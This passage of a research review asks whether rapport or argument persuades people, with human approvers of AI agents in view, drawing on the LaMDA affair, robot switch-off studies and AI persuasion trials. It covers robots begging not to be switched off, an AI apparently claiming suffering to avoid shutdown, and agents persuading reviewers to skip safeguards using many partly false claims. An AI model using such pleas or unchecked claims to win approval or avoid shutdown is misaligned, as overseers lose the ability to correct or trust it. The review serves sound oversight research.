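In April 2022, Lemoine shared a document with Google executives that was more cautious than his later statements. It stated that nobody could yet definitively answer the question of sentience, according to Popular Science's *Unpacking Google's 'sentient' AI controversy*. In the introduction to *Is LaMDA Sentient?* (Lemoine, 2022), the interview at the center of his case, he and a collaborator asked only that people examine LaMDA's argument. They reported that they had combined several chat sessions and edited some of their own prompts, but none of LaMDA's replies.

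Lemoine also said LaMDA wanted researchers to ask for its consent before experimenting on it and wanted to be treated as an employee (Story, 2022, *The Curious Case of LaMDA, the AI that Claimed to Be Sentient*). He brought in a lawyer to represent it, though he says in Lodewick (2022), *Google's suspended AI engineer corrects the record*, that LaMDA had asked for one and he only made the introduction. He also spoke to a representative of the House Judiciary Committee about what he considered unethical conduct by Google.

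Two senior Google managers looked into Lemoine's claims and dismissed them. A spokesman said there was no evidence that LaMDA was sentient and "lots of evidence against it". In June the company put him on paid leave for breaking its confidentiality policy, and by the end of July it had fired him. Before losing access, Lemoine wrote to a mailing list of 200 people that LaMDA was "a sweet kid" and asked them to take good care of it, but nobody replied.

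The case can't show whether rapport or argument persuaded him, because his months of conversation included both. His religious beliefs may have mattered more than either. His conclusion was also unusual. Google said that hundreds of researchers and engineers had talked to LaMDA and that nobody else had made such claims, though it did not say how many had done so for months.

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, one of the managers who rejected Lemoine's claims, wrote in *The Economist* that he too increasingly felt he was talking to something intelligent. That feeling did not lead him to accept Lemoine's conclusion.

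Lemoine's sympathy doesn't seem to have stopped him from doing his original job. He still contended that the chatbot was racist and biased, as Prater (2022) reported in *Google's AI chatbot*.

### Could such a system have interests?

Lemoine was probably overconfident, but it is an open question whether things could go well or badly for an AI system in a way that matters morally.

Lemoine's critics argued mainly that LaMDA's words were poor evidence of a mind. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus compared the impression of a mind to seeing a face in the moon. A system trained on human writing can produce sentences about loneliness whether or not it feels lonely. LaMDA's answers also varied with the person asking. When Tiku asked whether it thought of itself as a person, it said no. Lemoine replied that she had never treated it like a person, so it had told her what she wanted to hear. If so,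 it could also have been telling Lemoine what he wanted to hear when it claimed to be a person.

This objection removes most of Lemoine's evidence, but it does not show that the chatbot lacks feelings. If a chatbot's talk of feelings is uninformative, so is its denial that it has any. Whether it has feelings then has to be judged on other grounds, such as how the system works and which theory of consciousness is correct.

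The trial by Kirk and colleagues gives a reason to doubt that sympathy is a good guide to which systems have interests. All five versions in the trial used the same underlying model, yet a month with a relationship-seeking version made people more likely to believe that AI systems in general are conscious. They had learned nothing more about AI in general than the other participants had. A friendly manner can therefore attract too much moral concern, and a system with real interests but a flat manner might attract too little.

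Too much or too little sympathy for a machine can do harm. Asking LaMDA for consent would have taken little effort, and ignoring a being that can suffer could be a serious wrong. But an AI system, or someone using it, could describe suffering to avoid a test or a shutdown. A reviewer can take the possibility of suffering seriously and still refuse to allow a dangerous action, because having interests doesn't make a system's requests safe.

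### Pleas from a robot

Philosophy Now's *AI and Human Interaction* uses the Lemoine case to challenge the common assumption that people relate most strongly to robots, since LaMDA had no body or face. Still, the most direct experiments have used robots to test whether people will stop a machine that asks them not to.

In *Daisy, Daisy, Give me your answer do!* (2007), Bartneck, van der Hoek and colleagues had people play the code-breaking game Mastermind with a cat-faced robot for eight minutes. The robot gave good or bad suggestions, in an agreeable or a disagreeable way. Participants were told to switch it off afterward, and knew that this would permanently erase its memory and personality. When the time came, the robot begged to stay on, and its speech slowed as they turned the dial.

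All 38 people in Bartneck and colleagues' analysis switched the robot off. They took an average of 34.5 seconds when it had been intelligent and agreeable, and 11.8 seconds when it had been neither. Both qualities significantly increased the delay, but the groups had only 8 to 11 people each, and times varied widely within them. The delay might reflect sympathy, curiosity about what the robot would say next, or doubt about the instructions, but participants' reasons were not reported. The robot pleaded with everyone, so the experiment can't show what effect the plea had.

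In Horstmann, Bock and colleagues' *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants* (2018), 85 people, mostly students, spent about ten minutes with a small humanoid robot, planning a week and answering questions. The robot joked and talked about itself with some participants and kept to the task with the rest. A voice over a loudspeaker then told participants they could switch the robot off if they liked. For about half of them, the robot said it was scared and asked them not to.

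Most of the 43 people who heard the objection still switched the robot off, but 13 left it on (30%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 19% to 45%). Only 1 of the 42 who heard no objection left it on. Nobody had told the 13 to switch the robot off, so they were not refusing to, and they lost nothing by leaving it on.

The robot's single plea affected what people did, but its social style over ten minutes of interaction had no significant effect on this choice. Participants liked the sociable robot more, and those who liked it more felt more stress afterward, but liking did not explain how long they hesitated. They hesitated longest, 14 seconds on average, when the businesslike robot objected, compared with 6 seconds when the sociable one did. Horstmann and colleagues suggest that the emotional outburst conflicted with people's impression of the businesslike robot.

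All 14 people who left the robot on explained why, and some gave more than one reason:

- Eight felt sorry for it, usually because it had said it was afraid.
- Six did not want to act against its will.
- Three said they had been free to choose.
- Two wondered whether the interaction might continue.
- Two were afraid of doing something wrong.
- One was surprised by the objection.

The first reason is sympathy. The second could be reasoned moral concern, because respecting someone's will doesn't require pitying them, but one person who gave it also said they would have felt guilty. People explained their decisions afterward, so their stated reasons may not be what moved them at the time.

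Instructions probably matter too. Horstmann and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which an experimenter told people to give a robot increasingly strong electric shocks. The participants showed compassion for the robot, but all of them went to the maximum, compared with 40% in the matching experiment with a human victim. Everyone in the 2007 switch-off experiment also had instructions. Sympathy may influence people more when the choice is theirs, as it often is for an approver, than when someone has told them what to do, but the experiments differed in too many other ways to establish this.

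### Attachment, sympathy and moral concern compared

The studies measured different responses, and few of them measured sympathy directly.

| Study | Response measured | What people did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| De Freitas and colleagues | Curiosity, anger, enjoyment and guilt | Kept chatting |
| Guingrich and Graziano | Attachment, as continued use | Mostly stopped using the chatbot |
| Kirk and colleagues | Attachment, and beliefs about AI consciousness | Said goodbye, in 44% of cases |
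| Bartneck and colleagues | Hesitation, which may reflect sympathy | All switched the robot off |
| Horstmann and colleagues | Liking, and stated reasons that included sympathy and respect for the robot's will | 13 of 43 left the robot on after its plea |

People can come to believe that AI is conscious without weighing reasons, so the belief alone doesn't show reasoned moral concern. None of these studies tested whether participants could defend their concern or would drop it when given a good counterargument. Lemoine, by contrast, expressed reasoned concern, sympathy and attachment. He argued for LaMDA's right to consent, worried about its welfare and wrote on his blog that he missed it.

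The robot's plea also combined sympathy with argument, because if the robot really was afraid, that would be a reason to leave it on. To separate the two, an experimenter could compare the frightened plea with an objection, made in a flat voice, that switching the robot off would destroy unsaved data. Some participants would need to be able to check that the data was already safe, so that the experiment could show which appeal led more people to leave the robot on when they should have switched it off.

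## Persuasion trials in which facts outdid personal appeal

Some of the most direct comparisons of personal appeal with argument come from research on political persuasion, where researchers can randomly assign people to hear one or the other. Personal appeal worked better in the best-known experiments with human persuaders, but facts mostly worked better in larger trials with AI models. Nearly all of these studies measured what people believed afterward, though one measured donations.

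### Stories on the doorstep

In deep canvassing, a campaigner visits a voter at home, listens without judging and exchanges personal stories related to the issue. *Reducing exclusionary attitudes through interpersonal conversation* (Kalla and Broockman, 2019) tested this approach in three field experiments with 230 canvassers and 6,869 voters.

The first experiment was about unauthorized immigrants and took place in Tennessee and California before the 2018 midterm elections. Voters first completed an online survey that seemed unrelated to canvassing. Canvassers then visited them and followed one of three scripts. In the full conversation, canvassers asked for the voter's opinion, talked about immigrants they knew and invited the voter to describe a time when someone had shown them compassion. They did not criticize hostile remarks, but they corrected common misconceptions and explained why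 they supported more welcoming policies. The shorter conversation left out the stories but kept the corrections and explanations. The placebo was a one-minute chat about another subject.

The canvassers reached 2,374 voters, whom the researchers surveyed again about a week, a month and four and a half months later. The full conversation made attitudes toward immigrants 0.08 standard deviations more favorable, averaged over these surveys. The shorter one had an effect of 0.02, which could easily have arisen by chance. The difference between the two effects was significant (p < .01).

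An effect of 0.08 is small. A randomly chosen voter from the full-conversation group would have a more favorable attitude than one from the placebo group about 52% of the time. But the effect lasted unusually well. On policy questions, it was 0.11 after a week and still 0.08 in the final survey, even though immigration was a major issue in the election campaign.

The experiment compared stories plus arguments with arguments alone. No voter heard only stories, so it shows that stories added something to these arguments, not that stories work better than arguments. The full conversation also lasted 11 minutes on average, and the arguments-only one 5. Kalla and Broockman doubt that length explains the result, because longer conversations were no more effective in their second experiment.

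An experiment on attitudes toward transgender people suggests that trading personal stories may not be essential to changing them. Some canvassers traded stories with voters and showed them a video in which a transgender woman described a restaurant manager trying to make her use the men's restroom. Others showed and discussed the video without trading stories. Both versions had an effect of 0.08, although the experiment was too small to rule out a meaningful difference between them. Another experiment, by telephone and without the video, had an effect of 0.04.

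If a stranger's story on a phone screen works about as well as two people confiding in each other, some of the effect probably comes from learning about another person's life. In *Which Narrative Strategies Durably Reduce Prejudice?*, Kalla and Broockman (2023) later distinguished three ways of using stories and found support for "perspective-getting", or hearing about someone else's experiences.

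### Eight instructions for persuading people

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) compared facts with personal approaches on a much larger scale. Across three experiments, 19 language models tried to change the opinions of British adults on 707 political issues. The experiments had 76,977 participants in total, but many took part more than once, so there were 42,357 different people. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after exchanging messages with a model for about nine minutes on average.

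The researchers randomly gave the model one of eight instructions. The plain prompt was only to be as persuasive as it could, and the information prompt was to supply plenty of facts and evidence. The others were to tell stories, to appeal to the participant's moral values ("moral reframing"), to draw out the participant's views before arguing ("deep canvassing"), to stress that other people agreed, to use techniques from parliamentary debate, or to choose freely among all the strategies.

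The information prompt worked best, moving opinion by 10.60 points relative to a control group, compared with 8.34 for the plain prompt. Moral reframing and deep canvassing did significantly worse than the plain prompt.

In all three experiments, participants sent about one more message on average under the deep-canvassing prompt than under the information prompt. A model that asks questions naturally gets more answers, so this isn't a measure of rapport, but it shows that engaging people is different from persuading them. Models also gained only 0.43 points from having information about the participant, such as their initial opinion and reasons.

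These results agree with the experiments by Argyle's team, in which a motivational interview by GPT-4 was often the least persuasive approach.

### Information density

Hackenburg and colleagues attribute their results to information density, the number of checkable factual claims the model makes in a conversation. "Public support for this policy has doubled since 2010" would count as a claim, but "this policy is only fair" would not. The researchers used GPT-4o to count the claims, and its counts correlated strongly with professional fact-checkers' counts (r = 0.87).

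Prompts that produced more claims also changed opinions more. Each additional claim went with a further 0.30 points of opinion change (95% interval 0.23 to 0.38). The correlation between information density and persuasion was 0.77, but its interval runs from 0.09 to 0.99, so the true relationship could be very weak or nearly perfect. The interval is this wide because the analysis compares averages for only eight prompts, despite drawing on tens of thousands of conversations.

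The researchers randomized the prompts rather than the number of claims. A model told to supply facts may also sound more confident or stay closer to the subject, and either could help persuade people. The case for information density is stronger because training that made models more persuasive also tended to make them produce more claims.

### The loss of accuracy

The extra claims were often false. The accuracy of claims by a March 2025 version of GPT-4o fell from 78% under the other prompts to 62% under the information prompt. GPT-4.5's accuracy fell similarly, from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another.

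The number of false claims rose more than these percentages show, because the same version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation under the information prompt and fewer than 10 under the others. A participant given the information prompt's version would therefore have read roughly twice as many true claims, but at least four times as many false ones (about 10 instead of 2).

Falsehood itself doesn't seem to persuade people. Across the experiments, conditions with more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. The researchers also told one model, Llama-3.1-405B, to make things up, and it became no more persuasive. This second test is weak because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

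It matters little to a reviewer whether false claims cause persuasion or merely accompany it, because either way the most convincing version of an AI system may also make the most false claims.

### Debaters and professional canvassers

Language models might be bad at personal appeal, so it is useful to compare them with skilled people. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 participants. Participants chatted by text without being told whether their partner was a person or an AI. The first three experiments measured opinions on ten British policy issues. The models, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, had instructions to provide information. The best human persuaders could win prizes of up to £1,000.

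| Human persuaders | Preparation | Opinion change, in points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 132 ordinary people | None | 4.7 |
| 19 professional canvassers | Received the issues a week ahead | 6.9 |
| 87 winners of a persuasion tournament | About 13 earlier conversations | 7.2 |
| 56 elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | 8 more hours, with a tool that showed what the AI would have written | 9.7 |

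The models moved opinion by about 13 points, significantly more than any of the human groups, which included canvassers and debaters. The canvassers had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers, yet they did worse than the debaters, who specialize in argument. That gap is small, though, and the two groups took part in different experiments.

The models had an obvious advantage in length and speed. They wrote about 294 words per message in less than a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the models to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the models' lead over the coached debaters disappeared (difference 0.0 points, 95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). The number of claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12.

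Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that the models' advantage came from the amount of information they could deliver. Participants' ratings partly support this. The limits reduced ratings of the model's arguments, and of how much people had learned, by about 12 points each. But they also reduced ratings of feeling understood by 6.8 points and of enjoying the conversation by 6.4, possibly because a model that answers instantly and at length seems more attentive. The limits therefore reduced something close to rapport as well as information, and the experiment can't completely separate the effects of the two.

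### Donations to charity

The fourth experiment measured donations to Save the Children. Participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years, and could then donate any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a control conversation, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the model increased it by 21.3 pence. The difference of 14.7 pence was highly significant.

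The model was told to give concrete facts about what a donation would achieve, but the result doesn't show that these facts were what worked. Participants rated the model above the canvassers on everything they were asked about, including empathy and emotional effect. The largest differences were in helping people plan to donate and in leading them from small commitments to larger ones, which resembles Cialdini's principle of consistency.

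More facts may not always lead to more action. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research in which information-dense conversations were less effective at getting people to take political action, and a model's effect on attitudes did not predict its effect on behavior. This exception is important because a reviewer's approval is an action. The donation also involved little sacrifice, since losing part of a £1 bonus is minor compared with the harm a false approval can do.

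### Conspiracy theories

Opinions about policy rarely have a correct answer, but many conspiracy theories are false, so a change of mind about them can be an improvement. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo received this description and tried to talk them out of the belief over three rounds of messages, which took about eight minutes. A control group talked to the model about something else.

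The two main experiments included 2,190 believers. On a 100-point scale, belief fell 16.8 points more than in the control group in the first experiment and 12.3 points more in the second. About 27% of the people who discussed their theory in the first experiment no longer leaned toward believing it, compared with 2% of the control group. Their average belief had not significantly rebounded two months later. Belief fell by 5.8 points even among people who called the theory extremely important to their view of the world.

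Psychologists have often explained conspiracy beliefs by needs such as control, certainty or feeling special, which implies that evidence should do little to change them. Costello and colleagues argue that earlier corrections failed because they were too general to answer each believer's own reasons. But the AI conversations in their study had larger effects on people who trusted AI and institutions more.

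GPT-4 Turbo was also polite and often sympathetic to the believer, so the original experiments can't show that the evidence was what reduced belief. Two follow-ups removed one element at a time. *Just the facts* assigned 1,297 people to eight versions of the conversation. The model still reduced belief when it offered facts without otherwise trying to persuade, when it kept its answers short and when participants knew it was meant to change their minds. The effect disappeared only when the model had to persuade people without presenting any counterevidence. In the other follow-up, which David Rand described to Nieman Lab, the researchers told the model to stop building rapport and just present the facts. It worked as well as before, though Rand suspected that outright rudeness would have done harm.

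These follow-ups are among the strongest evidence against the claim that rapport matters more than argument. The effect disappeared when the evidence was removed but did not change noticeably when the friendliness was. The test of evidence had only about 160 people per version on average, so it could have missed moderate differences between the versions that worked. Facts should also be unusually useful on the subject it covered, since the participants had just listed factual reasons for their belief.

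The speaker's identity also seems to matter little. In *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, an experiment with 955 people, neither presenting the model as a human expert nor giving it a more humanlike tone made a significant difference.

But these experiments can't show that factual conversation makes people more discerning, because they didn't test whether the model could also talk people out of true beliefs. Later research by Costello's team, which Hackenburg and colleagues cite, found that models can persuade people to adopt conspiracy theories as well as reject them.

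### Evidence on the other side

*Durable attitude change using active processing* (Sheen, 2025) reports a result that seems to favor stories. GPT-3.5 tried to persuade Americans that buying and selling kidneys should be legal, using one of four styles: appeals to the overall good, appeals to moral duty, emotional appeals or stories. The study started with 632 people, including a control group who wrote about their own opinion. All four styles had an immediate effect. Seven weeks later, only the people who had been given stories held views significantly different from those they started with.

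These results don't show that the effect of stories lasted better than that of the other styles, because the styles did not differ reliably from one another. Stories had an effect of 0.22 standard deviations, with a p-value just below the usual threshold for significance (p = .045). The other styles had effects between 0.14 and 0.19, with p-values just above it. The four styles combined did not differ significantly from the control group at that point either. After 18 weeks, the effect of stories was no longer significant and was almost identical to the effect of appeals to the overall good (0.24 and 0.25).

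A more serious challenge to the information prompt comes from *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, in which Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) gave newer models the same prompt that Hackenburg's team had used in 2025. In their first experiment, with 12,988 people, it had no overall advantage over a plain prompt. On immigration, conversations with the information prompt raised support for the model's position by 19.6 percentage points, compared with 21.0 for the plain prompt. On the minimum wage, the figures were 13.9 and 13.3.

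Models responded differently to the information prompt, which the average doesn't show. The prompt reduced GPT-4.1's effect from 17.1 to 12.7 points, while Claude, Gemini and Grok did slightly better with it. More facts are therefore not always more persuasive, possibly because newer models already use plenty of facts without being told to and the extra instruction sometimes makes their messages worse. Chen and colleagues didn't compare facts with a personal approach, so their experiment weakens the case for adding facts but doesn't strengthen the case for rapport.

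### Why the doorstep results differ

Kalla and Broockman found that arguments alone had almost no effect, while in the AI trials facts were usually the most effective approach. Timing may explain much of this disagreement. Researchers in the AI trials normally asked for people's opinions immediately after the conversation and in the same survey, whereas Kalla and Broockman waited at least four days and used surveys that seemed unrelated to the canvassing.

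When Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants from their 2026 opinion experiments five to ten months later, most of the change in opinion had gone. The models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. The effect on donations had also disappeared after about four and a half months. A doorstep argument that briefly changed opinions could therefore have appeared ineffective by the time of Kalla and Broockman's surveys.

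The lasting effects may be similar in size. If opinions on the 100-point scale had a standard deviation of 25 to 30 points, the models' remaining 1.9 points would equal about 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations, compared with an average of 0.08 for the full doorstep conversation. The comparison is rough because the issues, countries and delays were different.

The immediate effect often matters more for review, because an approver usually decides within seconds or minutes of reading an agent's explanation. Doubts that arise a month later come too late if the agent has already deleted a database.

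The arguments also differed. A canvasser had about five minutes and a few prepared points, while a model could produce dozens of claims and respond to each objection. Facts may also affect attitudes toward a group of people less than they affect opinions about policy. Nobody has tested both a detailed factual conversation and a skilled personal one on the same people and issue, then measured both effects months later.

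### Whether many unchecked claims count as argument

A stream of factual claims is an argument in the broad sense used here, even if some are false. But people may be responding to the number of claims rather than the reasoning, as with the longer list of arguments in Chaiken's experiment.

Hackenburg and colleagues accept that any of three explanations could account for their 2026 results. Each claim might persuade people a little, a longer list of claims might be more likely to include the one that matters to a particular person, or the length of the list might itself be convincing. Their data can't distinguish between these possibilities.

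Participants weren't good at checking the claims. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and people were as likely to feel they had learned a lot from false claims as from true ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated with whether participants thought the persuader had lied (r = 0.05). A typical 14-minute conversation contained about 37 claims, or roughly one every 23 seconds, which is too fast for anyone to check them all.

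The rate at which the effects faded is some evidence that people were not responding only to the number of claims. If they had been, the elaboration likelihood model predicts that the effects would have faded quickly. The AI models' effects faded a great deal, but proportionally no faster than those of the human persuaders, who made far fewer claims.

These trials therefore show that apparent evidence persuades people, but not that good evidence does. A reviewer who resists flattery but accepts an agent's twelve reasons without checking any of them is still easy to mislead. However, reviewers can check some of what an agent tells them, whereas the trial participants had to judge claims about national policy from a chat window.

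### Whether a model can stand in for a canvasser

A model prompted to use deep canvassing may do badly because of the prompt, the model, or deep canvassing itself. Hackenburg and colleagues make this point about their 2025 trials and say that personal strategies might work better when people use them, especially if participants see AI as less empathetic. A canvasser can also describe a real immigrant friend, which a model doesn't have, and participants in those trials knew that they might be talking to an AI.

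The 2026 experiments partly address this objection because they included human persuaders who used personal strategies. In 71% of the human conversations, the persuaders said they had relied more on stories, the other person's values or careful listening than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-based ones. But the persuaders chose their own strategies, and may have turned to stories when they had few facts or when their partner seemed hostile.

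Hackenburg and colleagues also cite a study that tested listening more directly. Adding high-quality, nonjudgmental listening to video conversations did not make them more persuasive. This is better evidence than a model's imitation of listening, because the listeners were people and the researchers varied the listening separately.

For reviewers of AI, imitation is the more relevant test because the party seeking approval is a model, even if a human canvasser would do better. Models aren't necessarily bad at the personal approach. Participants in the donation experiment found Claude more empathetic than the professional fundraisers, and in the romance-scam trial a model earned more trust than its human counterparts over a week.

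None of these persuasion trials tested a relationship that had lasted for weeks, though. The persuaders and participants were strangers, and most conversations took less than 15 minutes. Hackenburg and colleagues note that text messages can be unusually effective when they come from friends, and that AI's advantage over strangers might not extend to people the audience already knows and trusts. An approver who has worked with the same agent for months may respond to it more as they would to a friend than as these participants did to a stranger.

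## An experiment that varied warmth and kept the arguments the same

In most of the persuasion trials, a model told to be personal also made different arguments from a model told to supply facts. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) kept the content the same and varied only how an AI assistant presented it. Participants also had to approve or reject something, so this is one of the closest tests of the claim about reviewers.

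### The flood-barrier decision

The analysis covered 407 people in the United Kingdom. Each read about Harborview, a fictional city considering an automatic flood barrier. Experts had identified risks in the project and recommended setting money aside for them, which would leave less for other public services. Participants said whether they would approve this risk budget and rated their confidence in the experts' evaluation from 0 to 100.

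They then talked to an assistant running on GPT-5.4, which used pre-written arguments that the experts had exaggerated the risks and that the budget was too high. It had instructions not to recommend a decision or openly disagree with the experts. Afterward, participants made the decision and rated their confidence again.

The experiment had four groups of 100 to 103 people. The assistant was warm in two groups, using greetings, praise and emojis, and neutral in the other two. In one warm group and one neutral group, it also tailored its explanations to the person's work, studies or hobbies. For a nurse, for example, it might have compared the barrier's sensors to a patient monitor. Every group got the same arguments, which were opinions rather than factual claims.

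Rejecting the budget meant giving up a precaution, so the assistant was in a similar position to an agent trying to get an approver to skip a safeguard. But the scenario had no correct answer, so the experiment can show whether people followed the assistant but not whether they became less discerning.

### Changes in confidence

The table shows how far average confidence in the experts fell and how many people who first approved the budget then rejected it.

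| Assistant | Fall in confidence (points) | Approvers who switched to rejection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neutral, not tailored | 11.5 | 41 of 68 (60%) |
| Neutral, tailored | 4.4 | 39 of 72 (54%) |
| Warm, not tailored | 4.0 | 42 of 73 (58%) |
| Warm, tailored | 8.2 | 44 of 78 (56%) |

The plain assistant reduced confidence the most. After adjustment for differences between participants, adding only warmth made the assistant less persuasive by 7.7 points (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 14.3), and adding only tailoring did so by 7.6 points. Adding both restored most of the effect, and the warm, tailored assistant did not differ significantly from the plain one (p = .29).

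Averaged over the tailored and untailored versions, warmth reduced persuasion by 1.9 points. That difference could easily be due to chance, so it isn't enough to conclude that warmth makes arguments less persuasive. The confidence interval runs from a reduction of 6.5 points to an increase of 2.8, so a large average benefit from warmth is also unlikely.

The crossover interaction between warmth and tailoring also needs replication. The study had an 80% chance of detecting an interaction of 0.24 on the standardized scale, but the observed interaction was 0.20. When a study has a fairly low chance of detecting an effect, estimates that reach significance tend to be too large.

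### Changes in decisions

Of the 291 people who first approved the budget, 166 (57%) rejected it after talking to the assistant. Only 11 (9.5%) of the 116 who first rejected it switched to approval. Overall, approval fell from 71% to 33%.

Warmth made no detectable difference to these decisions. Across the tailored and untailored versions combined, 86 of 151 initial approvers (57.0%) switched after talking to a warm assistant and 80 of 140 (57.1%) after talking to a neutral one. The 95% confidence interval for the difference extends about 11 percentage points in either direction. The experiment could therefore have missed an effect of 10 points, which would matter to an employer with many reviewers.

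The decisions changed much more than the confidence ratings. Average confidence in the experts fell only from 67 to 60, and many people therefore rejected a recommendation from experts they still largely trusted. That can be reasonable, since someone can accept the experts' account of the risks and still prefer to spend the money on other services. It also means an agent might get a reviewer to overrule a warning without convincing them that it is wrong.

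### The missing comparisons

Every group talked to the assistant, so some people may have changed their answers because they had time to think again. The survey also asked them to update their confidence "based on your interaction", which may have suggested that it should change. These influences probably don't explain why approvers switched six times as often as rejecters, but they make it hard to say how much of the change came from the assistant.

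The researchers also gave every group the same arguments. The experiment therefore shows only that warmth did not detectably add to the effect of a conversation that already contained arguments. It doesn't show that argument has more effect than warmth, because people may have responded to the reasons, to the fact that an AI system was giving them, or to both. It also can't show whether warmth makes up for a weak case, as liking seemed to do in Chaiken's first experiment, because no group heard weaker arguments.

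The difference in warmth was modest too. Participants rated the warm assistants 5.4 out of 7 for warmth and the neutral ones 4.5, so even the neutral ones scored above the midpoint of the scale. A cold or rude assistant might have done worse.

We can also learn little about rapport from greetings and emojis in one short chat. Half the participants finished the whole study, including the questionnaires, in about 12 minutes. Even the seven-day scam trial gave a relationship more time to develop.

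The decision had no consequences for participants, which should have made warmth more influential, according to the elaboration likelihood model. But participants had to ask the assistant a set of questions before they could continue, so they could hardly avoid its arguments.

### Why warmth and tailoring may have reduced persuasion

Yazan and colleagues suggest several explanations but tested none of them. The plain assistant may have seemed cold but competent, which can be an advantage when people want an accurate answer. Participants rated it slightly more honest and less biased than the other three, but the differences were not significant. Emojis may also have made the warm assistants seem less competent.

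Another possibility is that praise and personal references made people suspect that the assistant was trying to persuade them. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) provides some indirect support. It reports a trial of 1,500 people in which disclosing a chatbot's intent to persuade reduced the chatbot's effect on opinions by 6.8 points on a 100-point scale. Participants in the flood-barrier study weren't asked whether they suspected this.

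Tailoring may also have diluted the arguments. It added about 21 words to an average answer of 98, and references to someone's hobbies are irrelevant to a flood budget. But length can't explain the crossover, because tailoring added the same number of words to the warm assistant's answers without reducing their effect. The researchers suggest that personal references suit a warm assistant and seem out of place from a neutral one.

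*Contextualization and Reliance* (Yazan, 2026), which describes the published data, reports that the researchers collected personal information only from people in the tailored groups and told them the assistant would use it. Some of the apparent effect of tailoring could therefore come from being asked the questions or being told how the answers would be used. This doesn't affect the comparisons between warm and neutral assistants with the same tailoring.

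In an earlier experiment, *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (2025), 224 Americans discussed self-driving cars with an agent that either praised them or stayed neutral, and either adopted their opinion or presented both sides. Adopting the user's opinion made the neutral agent seem more authentic and the one that gave praise seem less authentic. In the flood-barrier experiment, by contrast, praise and adaptation to the user worked better together than separately.

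The two results don't strictly conflict, because they concern different ways of adapting to a user (adopting their opinion and using analogies about their job) and different outcomes (seeming authentic and persuading). Agreement may be the more powerful way to adapt. *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (Eder, Lechner and Jakesch, 2026) found in an experiment with 1,000 people that participants considered assistants that shared their opinions more trustworthy. The flood-barrier assistant never agreed with the user, and its tailoring had no significant effect on trust.

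### Trust and AI literacy

Yazan and colleagues measured two kinds of trust after the second decision. "Emotional trust" meant feeling secure, comfortable and content about relying on the assistant, which is the closest the study came to measuring rapport. "Competent trust" meant considering the assistant honest and unbiased. Participants with more competent trust tended to lose more confidence in the experts, while those with more emotional trust tended to lose less. Only competent trust significantly predicted rejecting the budget.

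This seems to be weak evidence against the claim that rapport sways people. The two kinds of trust were strongly correlated, which makes their separate effects hard to estimate. People may also have judged the assistant more honest because they had just taken its side.

More surprisingly, participants with higher AI literacy scores considered the assistant less honest and more biased, yet were more likely to end up rejecting the budget (p = .008). The scores came from participants' ratings, from 1 to 5, of their familiarity with seven terms such as "hallucination" and "token". In the statistical model, if one person has a 57% chance of rejecting the budget, another with the same trust in the assistant but a literacy score one point higher has roughly a 65% chance.

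People who know these terms may overestimate how well they can judge an assistant's advice. But familiarity with jargon is a doubtful measure of skill, and because no group made both decisions on its own, the study can't rule out that these people were more willing to change their minds in general. The result also depends partly on the analysis. An earlier version of the paper, with 380 participants, reported that literacy predicted a larger loss of confidence in the experts too, but that relationship was not significant in the later analysis.

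### Warmth when the answer is wrong

In *The Decision to Verify*, the same team (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) gave 199 people six difficult factual questions, such as which animals other than primates first recognized themselves in a mirror. A chatbot suggested a correct answer to three questions and a wrong answer to the other three. Half the participants saw neutral answers, and half saw the same answers rewritten with emojis, emotional language and the opening "Amazing question!" Everyone could search the web.

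People agreed with the warm chatbot's wrong answers more often than with the neutral chatbot's (p = .030). After adjustment for other differences, such as trust in chatbots, the odds of agreeing were about twice as high with the warm chatbot. This is the clearest sign in either experiment that surface warmth can lead people to accept something they should refuse.

But warmth raised agreement with correct answers by almost as much, though that result narrowly missed significance (p = .057). Warmth may have made people more agreeable in general without making them much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. It also did not significantly reduce people's accuracy when the chatbot was wrong. Each question had four options, so some people who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer would have chosen another wrong one.

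Warmth also had no detectable effect on whether people checked other sources. Unlike in the flood-barrier study, AI literacy seemed to help: people with higher scores were more accurate when the chatbot was wrong. The two findings are compatible because following the assistant's advice about the flood budget was not necessarily a mistake.

### Chatbots with different personalities

Another experiment, *The Bots of Persuasion* (Genç, Niforatos and colleagues, 2026), varied the chatbot's arguments as well as its manner. In it, 360 people chatted for three minutes with a GPT-4o agent raising money for a fictional wildlife charity. The agent had one of eight personalities, which combined an optimistic or pessimistic attitude, an authoritative or submissive manner, and emotional or rational appeals. The emotional agents told personal stories and expressed grief or joy, while the rational ones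 cited statistics and research. Each participant then decided how much of a virtual €10 to give.

Donations did not differ significantly among the eight personalities (p = .07) or between emotional and rational appeals, but participants considered the rational agents more competent. As in the flood-barrier experiment, the agent's style had a clearer effect on people's opinions than on their decisions.

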